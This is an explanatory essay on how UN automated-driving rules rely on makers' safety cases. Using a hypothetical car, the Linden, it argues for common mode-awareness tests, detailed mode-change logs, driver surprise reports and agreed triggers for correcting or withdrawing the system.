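A fixed test gives every maker the same task and pass mark. American safety standards take this form because federal law requires them to be specific and objective. Under R185, each maker instead argues that its design is safe, and the authority decides whether the argument is good enough.

Safety cases adapt better to new designs than fixed tests do. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir welcomed the UN rules as neutral about technology and types of use. A test written for the Linden's buttons and steering-wheel light would be useless for a car that passengers start by voice. Makers can also design specifically to pass a fixed test. In 2015 Volkswagen admitted that software in its diesel cars recognised emissions tests and reduced pollution only during them.

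This flexibility makes results hard to compare. The UN rules require a system to be at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver. Under draft guidance listed by GlobalAutoRegs, a maker may show this by comparing the system with a model of such a driver, by assessing its behaviour directly, or in other ways, and no approach is considered better in advance. If one maker reports that 0.5% of owners in a survey didn't know which mode the car was in, and another reports 1% of first-time drivers in a simulator, neither the authority nor a buyer can tell which car is less confusing.

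A safety case also depends on the honesty and imagination of the people who write it. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. The aircraft had a safety case, but Charles Haddon-Cave's official review found in 2009 that the people preparing it had widely assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway". Nancy Leveson argued in 2011 that anyone trying to show that a system is safe will tend to notice the evidence in favour, and that analysts should try to show that it is unsafe. An authority can therefore pay a second team to write the best possible case against the Linden.

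The dispute is easier to settle for mode awareness than for driving performance, because the same questions suit almost any design. A tester can ask "Who is driving?", "What must you do now?" and "What will the car do next?" whether the car has two buttons or no steering wheel. The UN rules should therefore keep the safety case but add a common user test, with scenarios chosen by the authority and results published in the same form for every car. This would take very little freedom from makers. China's use of outside testers is a step towards such a test, though the testers would also need to recruit ordinary drivers.

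### Why crash counts miss mode confusion

The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, argues in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) that a car's ability to drive does not show that an ordinary driver can operate it safely, and that experience on the road will be the true test. Motoring clubs therefore have reason to watch the new systems closely after approval. But crashes are a poor measure of whether drivers know which mode the car is in, because most confusion causes no harm.

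Suppose 100,000 Lindens each make 300 motorway trips a year, drivers misread the mode on one trip in 10,000, and one confusion in 1,000 leads to a crash. That makes an average of 3,000 confusions and three crashes a year. Chance alone would produce seven or more crashes in about 3% of years, so seven is a reasonable threshold for raising the alarm. If an update then doubles the rate of confusion, the average rises to six crashes a year, but the count reaches seven in only 39% of years, so the authority would probably miss the change. If the maker detects even one confusion in 20, its count rises from 150 to 300, an increase too large to be due to chance.

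Crash reports also seldom record what the driver believed. A Linden driver who was reading while Assist was on would probably be described as "inattentive", even if the driver thought Pilot was on.

Safety engineers call crashes and injuries lagging indicators, and they call warning signs such as near misses leading indicators. The European Commission tested two leading indicators on 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes from SHRP2, a large American study of everyday driving (GlobalAutoRegs). On a scale where 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the vehicle in front scored 0.88 at telling crashes from normal driving, and the time left before a collision scored 0.83. Both are useful, but mode awareness needs its own indicators, because the distance to the vehicle in front would not reveal that a Linden driver is reading in Assist on an empty motorway.

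### What to record

Under the draft guidance, a driver could use the car's display to look up when the system was activated and deactivated, with some limits on access to exact times to protect privacy. Investigators need the exact times because, if a crash happened at 8:14:07, it matters whether the system was deactivated at 8:14:05 or 8:14:09.

To reveal mode confusion, the Linden's log should contain more than the UN rules are likely to require:

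- the time of each change, to a tenth of a second, with the old and new modes
- the cause, such as a button, a pedal, a limit or a failure
- the message, sound or vibration that the car gave
- the driver's gaze and grip on the wheel for ten seconds before and after
- button presses that had no effect

A log of mode changes alone would not show where the driver looked afterwards. A driver who presses the unlit Pilot button, then presses Assist and looks down at a book has very probably confused the two. Another driver may steer around debris, which ends Pilot, and look back at a phone four seconds later. Neither record is enough to establish what the driver believed, so the maker should include these drivers when it questions owners about unusual takeovers, preferably on the same day.

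Drivers can report surprises themselves. Since 1976, NASA has run a confidential system through which American pilots report incidents that caused no accident. A car could offer something simpler, such as saving the previous 30 seconds of data when the driver says "That surprised me". Ten similar reports can reveal a fault that nobody had thought to look for, although such reports cannot measure how often surprises happen, because most people won't bother to make one.

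The UN rules require makers to report "critical and significant occurrences", according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems*. If a driver reads for a minute in Assist and arrives safely, that may not count as either, so the Linden's approval separately requires reports of surprises. This requirement has to include Assist, because R185 does not cover it. R171 has a section on monitoring supervised systems, according to the contents of the European Union text.

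The authority should be able to inspect the system's logs as well as the maker's summary of them. In October 2023 a driverless car operated by Cruise in San Francisco hit a pedestrian whom another car had thrown into its path. The Cruise car stopped, then dragged her about six metres as it tried to pull over. Cruise left the dragging out of its early reports to NHTSA. In 2024 it admitted submitting a false report and paid a criminal fine of $500,000.

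### When to correct or withdraw

The authority and the maker should agree on triggers before the car goes on sale, when neither knows which triggers will be inconvenient. A first list for the Linden could look like this.

| Trigger | Response |
|---|---|
| One confirmed case in which nobody was steering and the car gave no warning | Disable the system concerned until the maker has found and corrected the cause |
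| One mode change that the expected-behaviour document does not describe | Explain it within a week, and correct the document or the software |
| Five reports of the same surprise | Reproduce it in the simulator with drivers who have not met it before |
| Twice as many suspected confusions per trip after an update | Stop the update, and tell drivers who already have it what has changed |
| An upper bound above 1% when owners repeat the prediction test | Stop selling cars with both systems until a new design passes |

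The thresholds are partly arbitrary and should change with experience. A maker could avoid crossing some of them by making surprises harder to report, so the authority should check how many reports arrive as well as what they contain. If reports suddenly stop, the voice command for making them may have stopped working.

If the maker switches Pilot off remotely overnight, some drivers may use Assist as if it were Pilot the next morning, as they might after the change in the temperature limit. At the next start, the car should display "Pilot is switched off for a safety check. In Assist, you must watch the road", and keep Assist unavailable until the driver confirms the message. During a drive, the maker should end Pilot remotely only through a normal takeover request.
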